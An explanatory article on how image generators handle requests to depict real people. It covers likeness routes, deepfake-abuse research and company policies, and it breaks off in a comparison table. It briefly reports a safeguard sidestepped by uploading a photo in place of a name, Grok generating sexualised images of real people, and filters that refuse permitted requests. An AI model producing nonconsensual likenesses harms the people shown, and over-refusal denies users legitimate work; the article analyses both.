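# How image-generation models should handle requests to depict real people

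## How a real person ends up in a generated image

An image generator is a program that makes a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. The leading products also accept photographs, which they alter or use as a basis for new pictures. Users can therefore ask for pictures of real people, such as themselves, a friend, a neighbour, a dead grandparent or a head of government. The results range from birthday cards to images that do lasting damage, so the people who build, release and host generators have to decide which requests to carry out. Their options depend on how the person gets into the picture, because each route puts different people at risk and gives different parties a chance to intervene.

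All these requests involve a likeness, meaning a particular real person's appearance, recognisable to people who know them. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) traces the idea through court cases, starting with an 1858 French ruling on unauthorised drawings of an actress on her deathbed. It finds no objective test for likeness. Courts mostly ask whether viewers would take the picture for the person, and a face is not strictly necessary. One man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was out of view. Research on image generators is narrower than the law on this point, since it nearly always measures faces.

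### From text or photograph to picture

Most well-known generators since 2022 have been diffusion models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) briefly explains the method. During training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, with the prompt guiding each step. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt. This basic procedure doesn't look up photographs, so whatever the model can show of someone's face comes from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

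A user can also upload a photograph along with the text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) announced an image generator, built into the company's general-purpose model GPT-4o, that could produce photorealistic pictures and transform existing images. The program may redraw the whole scene with the person in it, or it may change only part of the photograph. In a technique called inpainting, the user marks a region and describes what should go there, and the program fills that region and leaves the rest unchanged. Inpainting can remove a stranger from a holiday picture. The same ability to edit photographs makes nudification possible, which means altering a picture of a clothed person so that the person appears undressed. The face in the altered picture may be the unaltered face from the original photograph.

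### A name, a photograph, or extra training

The simplest way to get a likeness is to type a name. If the training data includes enough captioned photographs of someone, the model learns to associate their name with their face. Otherwise, it generates an invented face that fits whatever the name suggests about sex or ethnicity.

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how image models' ability to reproduce a person's face from their name varies with fame. The researchers took 1,269 people of widely varying fame, all with English Wikipedia entries, and gave each a fictitious near-miss name (Jodie Foster became "Jolie Fuster"). Four open-weight models each generated four images per name, and face-recognition software compared the results with a real photograph. Resemblance correlated moderately with fame (0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model). The researchers then tried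 to tell real names from fictitious ones using only the generated faces, because a name the model has learned tends to produce the same face every time, while an unfamiliar name produces a variety of generic ones. For the model SDXL-Base, this worked on 79% of all names and 90% of those in the more famous half. For the least famous tenth, who were still prominent enough to have Wikipedia entries, it worked about as well as guessing on every model.

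Models differ a good deal in how faithfully they reproduce named people. Stability AI's SDXL family did so more faithfully than the newer Flux family from Black Forest Labs. Nobody outside Black Forest Labs seems to know why, though users have speculated that the company rewrote the captions or removed names from them. The scores are also less reliable for some groups, because the software agreed with human judges much more closely on white faces than on Asian or Black ones, and more closely on men than on women.

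In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures of a person had to be in the training data before early versions of Stable Diffusion could produce a likeness. They could do this because the training pictures were public. For each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they estimated the number of training pictures, generated 1,000 images and looked for the count at which resemblance jumped. For the first generation of the model, the jump came at 234 pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For version 2.1, it came at 369 and 527.

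Those figures are rough. Verma and colleagues compared people who already differed in how often they appeared, because training new models on different numbers of pictures would have cost too much. Pictures also do not all count equally. One celebrity, Cacee Cobb, appeared in 706 training images, well over the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them, and the model drew her badly. The models are now old, and outsiders cannot repeat the count for the leading current ones because the companies behind them do not fully disclose their training data. Still, if a model needs anywhere near hundreds of public photographs captioned with a person's name, almost no one has enough except public figures, meaning people widely known through politics, entertainment, sport or similar. A name alone will rarely produce the face of a private person, meaning anyone who is not a public figure.

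With a photograph, a model can depict someone it has learned nothing about beforehand, and a single picture from a social media page is enough. Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, a guide for software developers, illustrates the feature with an office group photo assembled from separate pictures of five people. The guide reminds developers to make sure they have the necessary rights to whatever they upload, and the four colleagues who didn't make the image have to rely on that reminder.

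Uploading has become easier, and sometimes unnecessary. In 2026 Google began to let its Gemini assistant use a user's Google Photos library, with the user's permission, to make pictures "starring you and your loved ones". Sharon (2026), a product manager for Gemini, announced in June that eligible users in the United States would get the feature free and would no longer have to upload photographs of themselves. A family photo library contains many private people, most of whom did not give that permission.

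OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that uses live search results when generating an image. If such a search could fetch photographs of people, a user would need only a name to get an image of anyone with a picture online, and obscurity would mostly stop protecting people from such requests. A later edition of Google's *Nano Banana image generation* states that the models cannot use real-world images of people from web search "at this time".

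The last way a real person can end up in a generated image is through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. It usually produces an adapter, a small add-on file that teaches the model a new subject, such as one person's face. Hawkins and colleagues found that many creators of these files reported using as few as 20 photographs. Verma and colleagues estimated that the original training takes hundreds, because there the pictures of one person are scattered among billions of others, whereas fine-tuning can use pictures of that person alone. Most people with a social media account have 20 pictures online. The subjects that Hawkins and colleagues found on public sharing sites ranged from film stars to an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. They also looked closely at roughly 2,000 models for making deepfakes, which are realistic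 synthetic pictures of identifiable people, and found that 96% of the models depicted women.

Fine-tuning takes more work than uploading a photo, but people still do it because the finished adapter can produce any number of pictures, other people can download it, and it runs on models that no company monitors.

### Who is in a position to check

A hosted model runs on the company's servers, so the company can check every request and every image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the text of the request, the uploaded picture, the two together, and the finished image before the user sees it. Checking the text and picture together matters because a beach photograph and a request to change someone's clothes are each harmless alone but may not be in combination.

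An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer may ship a filter with the model, but it runs on the user's computer, and the user can leave it out. The developer doesn't see the user's prompts, the photographs they supply or the images they generate.

A hosted service can refuse prompts that name a famous person and can inspect uploaded photographs. The developer of an open-weight model can only try to keep the model from linking the name to the face, and nobody but the user can inspect the photographs. Adapters for a particular person's face circulate mainly among users of open-weight models, so anyone else can act only through the model's design before release or through the websites where people share the adapters.

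This problem used to be easier for hosted services. Bariach and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some of the most popular closed models could depict only people whose likenesses they had learned in training, which in practice meant famous people. Hosted services have since begun accepting uploaded photographs, so users can now generate images of anyone they have a photograph of. OpenAI also says that the greater realism of its newer model brings a risk of more convincing deepfakes of real people. A company that hosts its model is able to run checks, but it can choose to run very few.

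### Sorting the requests

It helps to consider separately who a request depicts and what the image would show. The person may be the user, someone else who has consented, a public figure, a private person who has not been asked, a child, or someone who has died. The image may show an ordinary scene, satire, an event that never happened, an endorsement of a product or cause, or sexual content. Most combinations of person and content include some requests that hardly anyone would object to.

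| Who | What | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Endorsement | A baker puts her own face on a flyer for her own bread |
| A consenting person | Ordinary scene | Colleagues in different cities agree to a joint office portrait |
| A public figure | Satire | A cartoonist draws a finance minister juggling piggy banks |
| A public figure | False event | A physics teacher shows a famous footballer taking a penalty on the Moon |
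| A private person | Ordinary scene | An office surprises a retiring colleague with a card of him at the helm of a yacht |
| Someone dead | Ordinary scene | A family repairs and colours a torn portrait of a great-grandmother |

Sexual images of children are illegal, and every rule under discussion here forbids them, so the debate concerns the rest.

A rule based on only one axis soon fails. A ban on depicting private people would block the retirement card and the office portrait. A rule based only on the scene could not distinguish the baker's flyer with her own face on it, which is fine, from the same flyer with a television chef's face, which is a false endorsement. The retirement card and a nude picture of the same colleague can start from the same uploaded photograph. The nude would be nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, real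 or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. Automatic checks have difficulty applying this definition because an image doesn't show whether the person consented.

Satire is also hard to distinguish from depictions of false events. Bariach and colleagues mention pictures of the actor Will Smith as Adolf Hitler in a fictitious Netflix series, and pictures of Pope Francis meeting "satanic priests", which fed conspiracy theories online. They count both as damage to reputation. A viewer might well take the Will Smith pictures for parody, but a parody of the Pope could look much like the pictures that fed the conspiracy theories. Whether an image deceives depends partly on its caption and where it appears, and a generator has no access to either.

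Bariach and colleagues conclude more broadly from this that most harms arise when someone distributes a likeness, not when someone generates it, since the person who made the picture knows it is artificial. The argument seems right for cartoons and false events, and it favours leniency when the user makes the request. It is weaker for sexual images, because anyone who holds the file already has power over the person shown. It also raises a practical difficulty, since a generator company can act when the picture is made but usually can't track it afterwards.

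### Measuring a check

Companies cannot have staff read every request, so they rely on classifiers, models that sort text or images into categories such as "shows a real adult". A classifier can put an item in a category where it doesn't belong or miss one that does belong, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each mistake happens.

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 50 of them break the rules. A classifier stops 60 requests, of which 40 break the rules and 20 do not. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking requests that it stops, is 40 out of 50, or 80%, so ten get through. Its precision, the share of stopped requests that break the rules, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. The 20 permitted requests that it stopped are called false refusals, and they make up about 2% of the 950 permitted requests.

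Now suppose that only 5 requests in 1,000 break the rules and the classifier is exactly as good as before. It catches 4 of the 5 and still stops about 2% of the permitted requests, or 21 of them. Precision drops to 16%, so about five out of every six users it turns away have done nothing wrong. A company can raise recall by making the check stricter, but the stricter check will usually refuse more retirement cards too. Published tests often measure only one of these two kinds of error. For instance, the main safety test in OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 consists of prompts designed to produce forbidden images, so it can measure how many bad images get through but not how many permitted requests the system refuses.

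## What research with victims shows about the harm

The more damage an image does, the more false refusals a company should accept to prevent it. Most research on that damage concerns non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Large surveys measure how many people are affected, and in a much smaller number of interviews, victims describe what they went through.

### How many people it happens to

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed adults in ten countries, including Mexico and South Korea. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, cite an earlier survey of three countries by some of the same researchers. The main recent sources on children are *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), by Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, and UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026).

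| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults in ten countries, 2023 | Someone made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake sexual video of them since they turned 18 | 2.2% |
| Earlier survey cited by Flynn and colleagues | 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Someone made, shared or threatened to share any digitally altered nude or sexual image of them | Over 14% |
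| Thorn | 657 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the US, late 2025 | Someone had ever made a deepfake nude of them | 4% |
| UNICEF | About 11,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries | Someone turned their picture into a sexual deepfake in the past year | Up to 4%, depending on the country |

The wording of the questions explains much of the spread. The 14% covers any digital alteration, including crude cut-and-paste jobs. The ten-country survey asked people who reported an altered image whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. This excluded people with faked still photographs, which are what nudification apps typically produce. The survey's 2.2% figure was therefore probably too low even in 2023, and the apps have become easier to find since. For comparison, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports that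 22.6% of respondents to the same survey had experienced some form of image abuse, real or synthetic.

UNICEF's statement is best known for its estimate that 1.2 million children were affected in a single year. UNICEF and its partners extrapolated that number from interviews with about 1,000 children per country, using population figures and rates of internet use. Thorn's 4% comes to roughly 26 teenagers. Thorn's earlier *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) put the figure at 6%, but that study surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and a gap of about a dozen answers between two different samples is not evidence of a decline. Thorn also recruited its respondents through their parents, who had to consent, so teenagers from less supportive homes were less likely to take part.

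These surveys all miss people who don't know that such a picture of them exists. Someone who makes a picture for his own use, or for a closed forum, has no reason to tell the person in it. The surveys also could not have picked up much of the wave of sexualised images that the chatbot Grok produced on the social network X around the end of 2025.

In surveys, men are more likely than women to say they have been deepfaked, although the material that researchers find online, including the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues examined, overwhelmingly shows women. In the ten-country survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said that someone had made a deepfake video of them. Among the teenagers Thorn surveyed, it was 5% of boys and 2% of girls. Umbach and colleagues suggest that blackmailers target men more often and may never post the pictures, and that the actresses and singers who fill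 the deepfake sites rarely answer surveys. Pranks among male friends probably add to the men's total. There are probably also more women than men who don't know that pictures of them exist, which would mean that the surveys undercount women most, but the surveys can't test this.

### What happens to the people shown

Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 victims and 10 perpetrators in Australia in June 2024, and believed theirs was the first peer-reviewed study to interview both. A recruitment company found the participants in its research database. This avoids the bias of recruiting through support services, whose clients are likely to be the worst affected, but it leaves out anyone unwilling to discuss the subject with a stranger for a small fee. Interviews with 15 victims can show what the experience consists of, but not how common it is.

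One woman was at work when she began getting messages about an account in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. Whoever set it up had mixed her own photographs with pictures of her face on another woman's body. A second woman learned about her picture from an emailed link, and still doesn't know who sent it or why. A third had a friend who threatened to make nude pictures of her and tell people she had sent them to him, pointing out that nobody would know they were fake.

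That threat bears on whether knowing that an image is fake lessens the harm. The victim always knows, but this helps her only if everybody else knows too and cares. In an overview of the research, Döring and Le (2026) argue that even a fabricated picture exposes women to an old form of shaming, because others judge women's sexual behaviour more harshly than men's. Respondents to the ten-country survey thought sharing real intimate images deserved criminal punishment slightly more than sharing deepfakes did, by 0.27 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But in an experiment that Umbach and colleagues summarise, Kugler and Pace found that people considered deepfake pornography highly harmful even when it was labelled as fake. Neither result comes from victims, and these interviews don't directly compare victims of real and synthetic images, which would be better evidence.

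Researchers mostly rely on studies of real images to understand the effects on victims' health. Umbach and colleagues review interview studies in which victims described post-traumatic stress, depression, suicidal thoughts, isolation, constant watchfulness and a fear that it would happen again. That fear is reasonable, since victims can't find out who has kept a copy. In a survey of 957 victims led by Nicola Henry, 61% reported negative feelings such as shame or fear about their most significant experience. The other 39% reported neutral or positive feelings, and some had found it funny. Women were more likely than men to report damage to their health, relationships or reputation.

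The associations are stronger among children, though for a broader category of abuse. UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) covers everything from unwanted sexual messages to the sharing of intimate images. Children who had experienced any of it were four times as likely as others to report suicidal thoughts or behaviour and self-harm. The abuse could well cause that distress, but abusers may also pick out children who are already struggling, and a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Studies that follow the same people over several years could, but they are rare in this field.

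The evidence of harm at work and school is mostly individual cases. Flynn and colleagues interviewed a man who had sent faked pictures of a former partner, who was also an employee, to chat groups connected with her workplace and to another group that included her adult daughter. Several victims described pictures that reached friends or relatives. Döring and Le describe how people deliberately use sexual deepfakes to shame women who are journalists, activists or politicians. The damage extends beyond the woman in the picture, because others may decide to stay out of politics or stop speaking in public. This harm is serious but almost impossible to measure, because researchers can't survey the candidates who never stood.

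Many victims tell no one. In the ten-country survey, 31% of people who had experienced any kind of image abuse had not reported it or told anyone. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* found that 62% of young people who had not been victims thought they would tell a parent, but only 34% of victims had. Three of the victims in Flynn and colleagues' study contacted the police. Officers advised one to change her phone number and another to delete the photo.

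Victims most urgently want companies to take the pictures down fast, according to Harlan, Jo and Crockett's *Mapping the Burden*, which draws on earlier research with survivors and describes the big platforms' reporting systems as onerous. But removal can start only after the victim has found the picture, and it doesn't reach copies that other people have saved. These limits are a good argument for stopping image generators from making the pictures, even if victims, who usually encounter the problem after a picture has been made, seldom put it that way.

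### Who makes the images, and why

The best figures on perpetrators come from a survey by Umbach and other researchers of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises the results. About 3.2% of respondents admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent. The rate was 6.1% in the United Kingdom and 2.6% in the United States. Eighteen percent of respondents had deliberately looked at such images.

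The American rate is the same as in the 2023 survey, although the newer survey also counted still pictures. This is evidence against a surge, but it isn't strong, because people may now be less willing to admit to something that the law and the news increasingly treat as a crime.

Perpetrators most often targeted a current or former sexual partner, which fits the research on real images. Such a perpetrator usually has plenty of photographs of the victim, so a filter that recognises only famous names does not protect her. Döring and Le also count as victims the pornography performers whose bodies appear with somebody else's face, a group most studies overlook. These performers have not consented either, and they are not paid.

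People who had made images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or to show off. Those who had shared them most often called it fun or a joke. A smaller but substantial share, 22% of makers and 26% of sharers, said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation.

The interviews by Flynn and colleagues help explain those answers. One perpetrator described the buzz of finding out what was possible. Another, Louis (the names are pseudonyms), said that his friends had admired the workmanship. Luca made pictures of his male friends in sex acts with other men for stag parties, and had some printed on T-shirts. Eugene, whose boyfriend had cheated on him and left, put altered pictures of the man on dating apps and said he deserved it. Deon belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures of a member's former girlfriend. The group justified this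 by saying that she had already put photographs of herself on OnlyFans. None of the perpetrators interviewed had faced a legal penalty, and nearly all played down the harm in their own case while granting that the same thing could hurt somebody else.

Several perpetrators also remarked on how easy it had been. Luca searched on Google, found a website and uploaded a picture. If curiosity and showing off are the usual reasons, a refusal by a mainstream product should deter a fair number of people who wouldn't go to much trouble. It would be less likely to stop Eugene, who was angry enough to keep looking. No study here directly tests whether refusals deter people, and people who have done something shameful have an obvious motive to call it curiosity. All ten perpetrators interviewed shared what they made, which is hard to explain by curiosity alone.

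### Scams and false scenes

Some of the harm is financial. Four of the 15 victims in the Australian interviews had met someone online who then demanded money and threatened to send faked sexual pictures to their friends. At least two of them had done nothing sexual on camera. One man's blackmailer made the picture from a shirtless photograph on the man's Facebook page and sent it to one of his friends when he refused to pay. According to research reported in Policing Insight, 14.5% of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries had experienced sextortion, meaning threats to share intimate images. That figure includes threats with real images, so it is only an upper limit for threats with fakes.

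There is much less evidence of harm to people shown in false political scenes, and it is mainly about attitudes. Umbach and colleagues cite two studies in which people judged deepfakes less harshly when the purpose was humour or entertainment. They also cite the philosopher Keith Harris, who argues that viewers can come to associate a person with something false even when they don't believe the picture. This would apply to the fabricated scenes of Pope Francis that Bariach and colleagues describe. The argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement of harm. A company that wanted to be as strict about political scenes as about NCII would need reasons beyond the recorded harm to the people shown.

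### Whether an image that nobody else sees does harm

A user may want a sexual picture of a real person only for himself. In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman named the resulting problem the "pervert's dilemma". It arises from three beliefs that many people hold at once:

1. There is nothing wrong with a private sexual fantasy about a real person.
2. It is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of that person without consent, even if the maker never shows it to anyone.
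3. A deepfake that stays private does not differ from a fantasy in any way that matters morally.

The three beliefs can't all be true. As Umbach and colleagues summarise it, Öhman argues that the third belief, that making such pictures is comparable to daydreaming, holds only if one looks at a single picture in isolation, and fails once one considers inequality between the sexes and violence against women.

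This answer needs a further explanation of why pictures make matters worse and fantasies don't, since both come from the same unequal society. It also fits Eugene's case badly, because his victim was a man and the wrong done to him seems no less serious.

Even a picture kept private puts the person shown at risk without their agreement, because other people can find it, copy it or steal it. The surveys give this some support. In the ten-country survey, 1.0% of respondents said they had made deepfake pornography and 0.7% said they had posted or sent it. Even if everyone who shared the material had also made it, about three in ten makers had kept it to themselves, though the numbers are so small that the true share could be quite different. But 1.0% of respondents, including some of the same people, had threatened to share such material, and a blackmailer can use a picture that nobody else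 has seen. Private pictures also come to light. Döring and Le quote a post by someone who had discovered that a boyfriend was making deepfake pornography of the writer's friends and family, a discovery that could do damage even if he had sent it to no one.

If a picture stays secret forever, the objection to it has to be that an act can wrong someone without hurting her, as when a man watches a neighbour undress through a window and she never finds out. The comparison is imperfect, because the man sees her real body and the user of a generator sees an invented one. Harlan and colleagues nonetheless hold that synthetic images violate what the legal scholar Danielle Citron calls intimate privacy, the norms that govern access to people's bodies and intimate lives. On this view, the victim loses her say over who may use her likeness as sexual material, even if nothing secret is revealed. A sceptic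 can answer that the same reasoning would condemn a pencil sketch kept in a locked drawer, which few people want to forbid. If the sketch seems tolerable and the photorealistic picture doesn't, a good part of the objection to the picture must rest on the harm it could cause if it got out.

Public opinion falls between the two positions. Brigham, Wei and colleagues, in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that someone had made a deepfake of them without consent. They strongly opposed its creation and opposed sharing it even more, particularly if it showed a sexual act, but some objected less to people who only sought out such material. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, gave short scenarios to 7,231 people in three countries. These respondents also generally condemned the images, but judged those made for personal use less harshly than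 those meant for distribution. They thought it worse to target an intimate partner than a celebrity. In the ten-country survey, by contrast, it made almost no difference whether the deepfake showed a celebrity or an ordinary person, and none of these findings suggests that the public would accept sexual images of people because they are famous.

Opinion polls can't settle whether the secret picture is wrong, but a company that runs a hosted model doesn't have to settle it. The company can't tell which users will keep their pictures to themselves. Its own servers would also be making the picture, so the act isn't private the way a fantasy is, and a user who is refused can still imagine whatever he likes. The question is harder for lawmakers who want to punish people for what they make on their own computers.

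## The rules companies set on who may be shown, and how

Companies that host image generators have tried four kinds of rule for pictures of real people. Some refuse to depict any identifiable person. Others allow adult public figures but refuse harmful content and let people opt out. Some require the person's consent, and others leave the decision to the user and the law. Most companies mix these approaches, and several have changed their rules after a public outcry.

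### Refusing everyone

OpenAI's rule for DALL·E 3, its main image generator before March 2025, came close to a ban on depicting real people. OpenAI later said it had used technical measures to try to prevent any image of a public figure. Because the model worked from text, blocking public figures blocked most of the likenesses it could have produced.

Google's Gemini assistant behaved similarly for a time. Digital Camera World's *Google's AI refuses to generate deepfakes unless you give it a photo* describes a test from September 2025 in which the chatbot declined to draw Donald Trump, saying that images of real individuals, "including public figures, could be misused". A chatbot's account of its own rules is a poor guide to company policy, but the risk of misuse is the usual reason for a blanket refusal. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026)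 bars contributors of AI images to its stock marketplace from naming real, known people in their prompts, titles or keywords.

The best argument for a blanket refusal comes from 2023, when the image-generation company Midjourney banned a user named Brown over a series of invented photographs of politicians cheating on their partners. Brown said he had never presented them as real, but admitted that other people had taken some of them and "shared [them] out of context". Futurism concluded that a no-exceptions rule "feels warranted", even for pictures made with the best intentions. A blanket refusal doesn't depend on how somebody later captions a picture, or on a guess about what the user intends.

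It also blocks pictures that everyone involved wants. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a company building a video service complained that Google's filter had blocked an artist who had signed a licence agreement with the company. That is one customer's account, but any filter that checks only whether a face is famous will block famous people even when they have given permission.

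A blanket rule can also still miss some requests. Gemini refused to draw Trump when the reviewer named him, but quickly produced a recognisable picture of him when the reviewer uploaded Trump's official portrait.

### OpenAI's change of mind

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o's built-in image generator and stopped trying to block pictures of adult public figures. It instead applied the safeguards it already used for edits to uploaded photographs of people. These were meant to block, among other things, erotic, hateful and certain violent pictures, and photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI said the change would allow "educational, historical, satirical and political speech".

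Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, gave a fuller argument that week in her essay *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. She argued that a special rule for public figures would require staff to decide who was "important enough" to count as one, and she wanted the same policy for everybody. Her solution was the opt-out list, which let "anyone who can be depicted by our models" decide for themselves.

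Her other argument was that companies hear about the offensive pictures they allow but never about the jokes or history lessons their refusals prevent. Jang objected to asking whether better memes are worth the risk that somebody will use them to hurt people, since this makes small everyday pleasures "justify themselves against hypothetical worst-case scenarios". She quoted a colleague's remark that "the safest model is the one that refuses everything", though such a model would not serve its purpose.

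Jang is right that a company that considers only its scandals will refuse too many requests. But the user gets the benefit, while the risk falls on the person in the picture, who may never have used the product. The surveys of victims show that the worst cases do happen. Her argument works best for non-sexual content, and OpenAI's policy refused sexual content anyway. There is much less recorded harm from cartoons of politicians and portraits of historical figures.

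### The trouble with opting out

An opt-out list leaves the work to people who don't want to be depicted. They have to know that the generator exists, find the form, and repeat the process for every other company that keeps a list. Politicians and film stars have staff to do this, but most people don't. A commenter under Jang's essay asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. The following July, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) offered the form only to public figures. Somebody therefore still had to decide who counted as a public figure, the judgement Jang had hoped to avoid.

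A person may also opt out only after the company has made many pictures of them. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a commentary in the University of Miami's law review, objects to this order of events in the case of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and argues that a person's likeness should remain "a matter of consent".

An opt-out list does too little for private people who have never heard of it, and people who worry about free speech object that it may also protect powerful people too much. If a finance minister can join the list, she can block cartoons of herself as well as fakes, and the politicians most eager to join may be the ones who most deserve satire. Neither Jang's essay nor OpenAI's 2025 guidance makes an exception for people in office.

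### Three days of Muse Image

Meta tried a much broader opt-out in 2026. On 7 July it launched Muse Image, an image generator in its Meta AI chatbot. A user could tag someone's Instagram account, and the program would use that person's photographs to put them in a picture. Tubefilter's *Meta's latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026) reports that Meta excluded private accounts and those of users under 18. Everyone else was included unless they changed a setting. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* adds that Meta didn't notify people when somebody used their likeness.

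Meta suggested using the feature to make party invitations or mock up creative projects with others. It said that adults could opt out "with just a couple clicks", and that the generator had protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people". If those protections worked, most of the remaining images would be fairly harmless.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, nevertheless called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, told the Washington Examiner (*Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts*, 2026) that this was a new use of photographs people had been posting for years, and that it "certainly wasn't on anyone's mind" when they signed up. The setting was in the "Sharing and reuse" part of the Instagram app's menu, and switching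 it off did not remove pictures that other users had already made.

The talent agency CAA called on Meta to "make protection the default". SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, urged all Instagram users to opt out. It called anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. On 10 July Meta withdrew the feature, saying it had "missed the mark", but kept the rest of Muse Image.

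Actors and their agents have a commercial interest in controlling likenesses because they earn money from them. Public Citizen and the Electronic Frontier Foundation have no such commercial interest, and they made much the same complaint. The feature was available for only three days, too short a time to learn how often people would have misused it, so its withdrawal is evidence about public opinion but not about harm.

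Meta defended itself by saying that it blocked harmful pictures, but its critics thought that using someone's face without asking was wrong even when the picture was pleasant. Muse also went much further than OpenAI's policy on public figures. It covered anyone with a public account, and the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) points out that a stranger needed only the username. Meta had been more careful a year earlier. When users supplied photographs to make pictures of themselves, it checked that the photographs showed the same person as a live photograph (Meta, 2025).

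### Asking first

During the Muse dispute, CAA argued that nobody should use a person's name or likeness "without clear, documented consent". The agency said artists should be able to set their own terms, monitor how others use their likeness, and prevent false endorsements. The principle extends easily to people who aren't famous, and it makes the person who wants the picture responsible for getting consent first.

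The *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy* of 3DExport, an online marketplace, requires sellers to get written consent from anyone whose likeness they use, including celebrities. OpenAI's rules for uploaded images are nearly as strict as written. Its *Service terms* (2026) forbid users to reproduce anyone's likeness from an uploaded image "without express consent and all necessary rights".

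OpenAI has relied more on users' promises over time. In December 2024 it told American senators in a letter that only a small group of Sora users could upload pictures of real people, because of the potential for misuse. It later announced in *Creating with Sora safely* that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that they had consent. Anyone willing to misuse a photograph would presumably also lie about having consent, so the strength of such a rule depends on how the company verifies it.

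Requiring permission would hinder satire and news even if companies could verify consent perfectly. Satirists don't ask politicians for permission, and politicians would grant it mainly for flattering pictures. CAA's statement contains no exception for satire or news. That omission makes sense for an agency that represents performers, but a rule without such an exception would be a poor general rule for an image generator.

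### Leaving it to the user and the law

For a time, xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, came closest to leaving the choice to its users. An earlier version of its *Acceptable Use Policy* let them use the service "as you see fit" if they obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected the company's guardrails, though it forbade pornographic depictions of real people. In January 2026, after the wave of sexualised pictures from Grok, X also based its restrictions on the law. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that the bot would stop making pictures of real people in a state of undress "where it is illegal".

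The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, argues for relying on existing law. FIRE's *Did Grok break the law?* notes that people can already sue over defamation, invasion of privacy and the misuse of their likeness, and that prosecutors can act on sexual images of actual children. FIRE says broad new restrictions "risk overreach, chilling lawful expression". A court judges a particular picture and how somebody used it, and can hear evidence about context that a generator never gets.

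FIRE argues against new laws, not company rules. It wants public pressure and the threat of lawsuits to make xAI improve its safeguards, and calls this "the preferred path". It considers a private company's design decisions far less dangerous than government control of speech. A company can't fairly cite FIRE's argument as a reason to have no safeguards. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, go further and contend that talk of free speech has obscured any ethical responsibility for real harm.

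Lawsuits and prosecutions also come after the picture exists, and a victim who doesn't know who made it has nobody to sue. The law is a reasonable way to deal with a disputed caricature, where a mistake can be corrected later, but it is much less adequate for sexual images, because nobody can reliably recover the copies.

The company, now called SpaceXSI, has since tightened its terms. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) drops the words "as you see fit" and forbids users to undress real people or show them in an intimate or sexual context.

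### The written rules compared

The current rules overlap more than the arguments about them suggest. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* and SpaceXSI's terms all apply to the companies' users. The entry for Meta comes from its statement to Axios about Muse Image, and that statement is much shorter than a full policy. The entry for the Chinese company Tencent comes second-hand from Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright*, a summary by a platform that offers many companies' models.

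| Company | Showing a real person | Sexual content | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No use of a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity"; express consent for likenesses taken from uploads | No non-consensual intimate content | No political campaigning or election interference |
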